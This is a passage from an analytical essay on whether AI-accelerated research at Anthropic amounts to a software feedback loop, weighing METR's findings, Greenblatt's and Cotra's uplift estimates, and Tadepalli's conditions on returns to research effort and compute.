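The feedback-loop condition requires each point of capability to add at least about 15% to research effort. METR's public figures show that capability is rising faster, but not how much labour uplift came with each point.

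Suppose Redwood Research was right that AI made labour 1.55 times as fast in April 2026, and Cotra is right that it made labour ten times as fast in October. In Greenblatt's model, with compute on trend, AI would then have raised research effort about 2.8-fold between those dates. That would meet the threshold only if the best models improved by fewer than seven points on Epoch AI's index over the same six months. If AI instead made labour three times as fast in October, the limit would be between two and three points.

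Anthropic's released models gained 16 points in the 15 months to May 2026, or between six and seven every half year. Internal models may have gained more, because METR found that progress was running at about double the earlier rate. With Cotra's figure, the loop could therefore have been close to the threshold or only half that strong, depending on a few points of internal progress that outsiders can't see. With a threefold uplift, it was very probably below the threshold.

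This calculation also assumes that r is 1 and combines two people's guesses, but it still shows why Tadepalli's objection matters for this definition. The more of the acceleration came from research compute, the smaller the software loop is and the larger the loop in which a company spends its growing revenue on more chips. Either loop could keep Anthropic accelerating, but only the software loop would continue if the supply of chips were fixed.

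### Returns to research effort and the two conditions

METR's finding is least informative about r. Suppose two companies, one with an r of 2 and the other with an r of 0.8, both triple their research effort overnight, with no loss from parallel work. Software progress immediately becomes three times as fast at both. Their rates diverge only as ideas get harder to find. If neither increases its effort further, then once their software has doubled, the first company progresses 2.1 times as fast as it did before the increase, and the second 1.3 times as fast.

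Anthropic's research effort kept increasing through AI labour, hiring and compute, which could hide the slowdown that a low r would cause. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that might help reveal such a slowdown, but Anthropic redacted them. Without those estimates and a matching record of research effort, a doubling of the pace is consistent with an r above or below 1.

The speed-up also doesn't show whether Tadepalli's two conditions are met. One depends on the ratio for automating tasks. Faster growth in capability might raise that ratio, but faster growth in research effort lowers it, and both probably happened. The other condition, which was harder to meet in most of Tadepalli's simulations, concerns how cheaply AI can do research work. The AECI provides no evidence about it because it measures what models can do regardless of what they cost to run.

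### A doubled rate and a rising rate

Most of these definitions require progress to keep accelerating, but METR's main estimate compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. They might then gain 20 points every year, or 30 and then 45. An analysis at the end of the second year that fits one rate to each period would give the same answer in both cases.

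A steady rate after the change wouldn't prove that the feedback is weak, because in Cotra's third step AI's uplift has to keep growing to hold progress at double the old rate. If uplift starts to grow faster than difficulty, progress speeds up again, and according to the subtitle of Cotra's article, a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. Forecasters have underestimated the pace before. For example, Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

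Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This makes continued acceleration at Anthropic more likely, but it isn't evidence that software alone could sustain it. According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts that compute for experiments won't hold Anthropic back during that time, because the company can add more. For the same reason, Tadepalli thinks a government trying to slow AI progress should consider limiting research compute.
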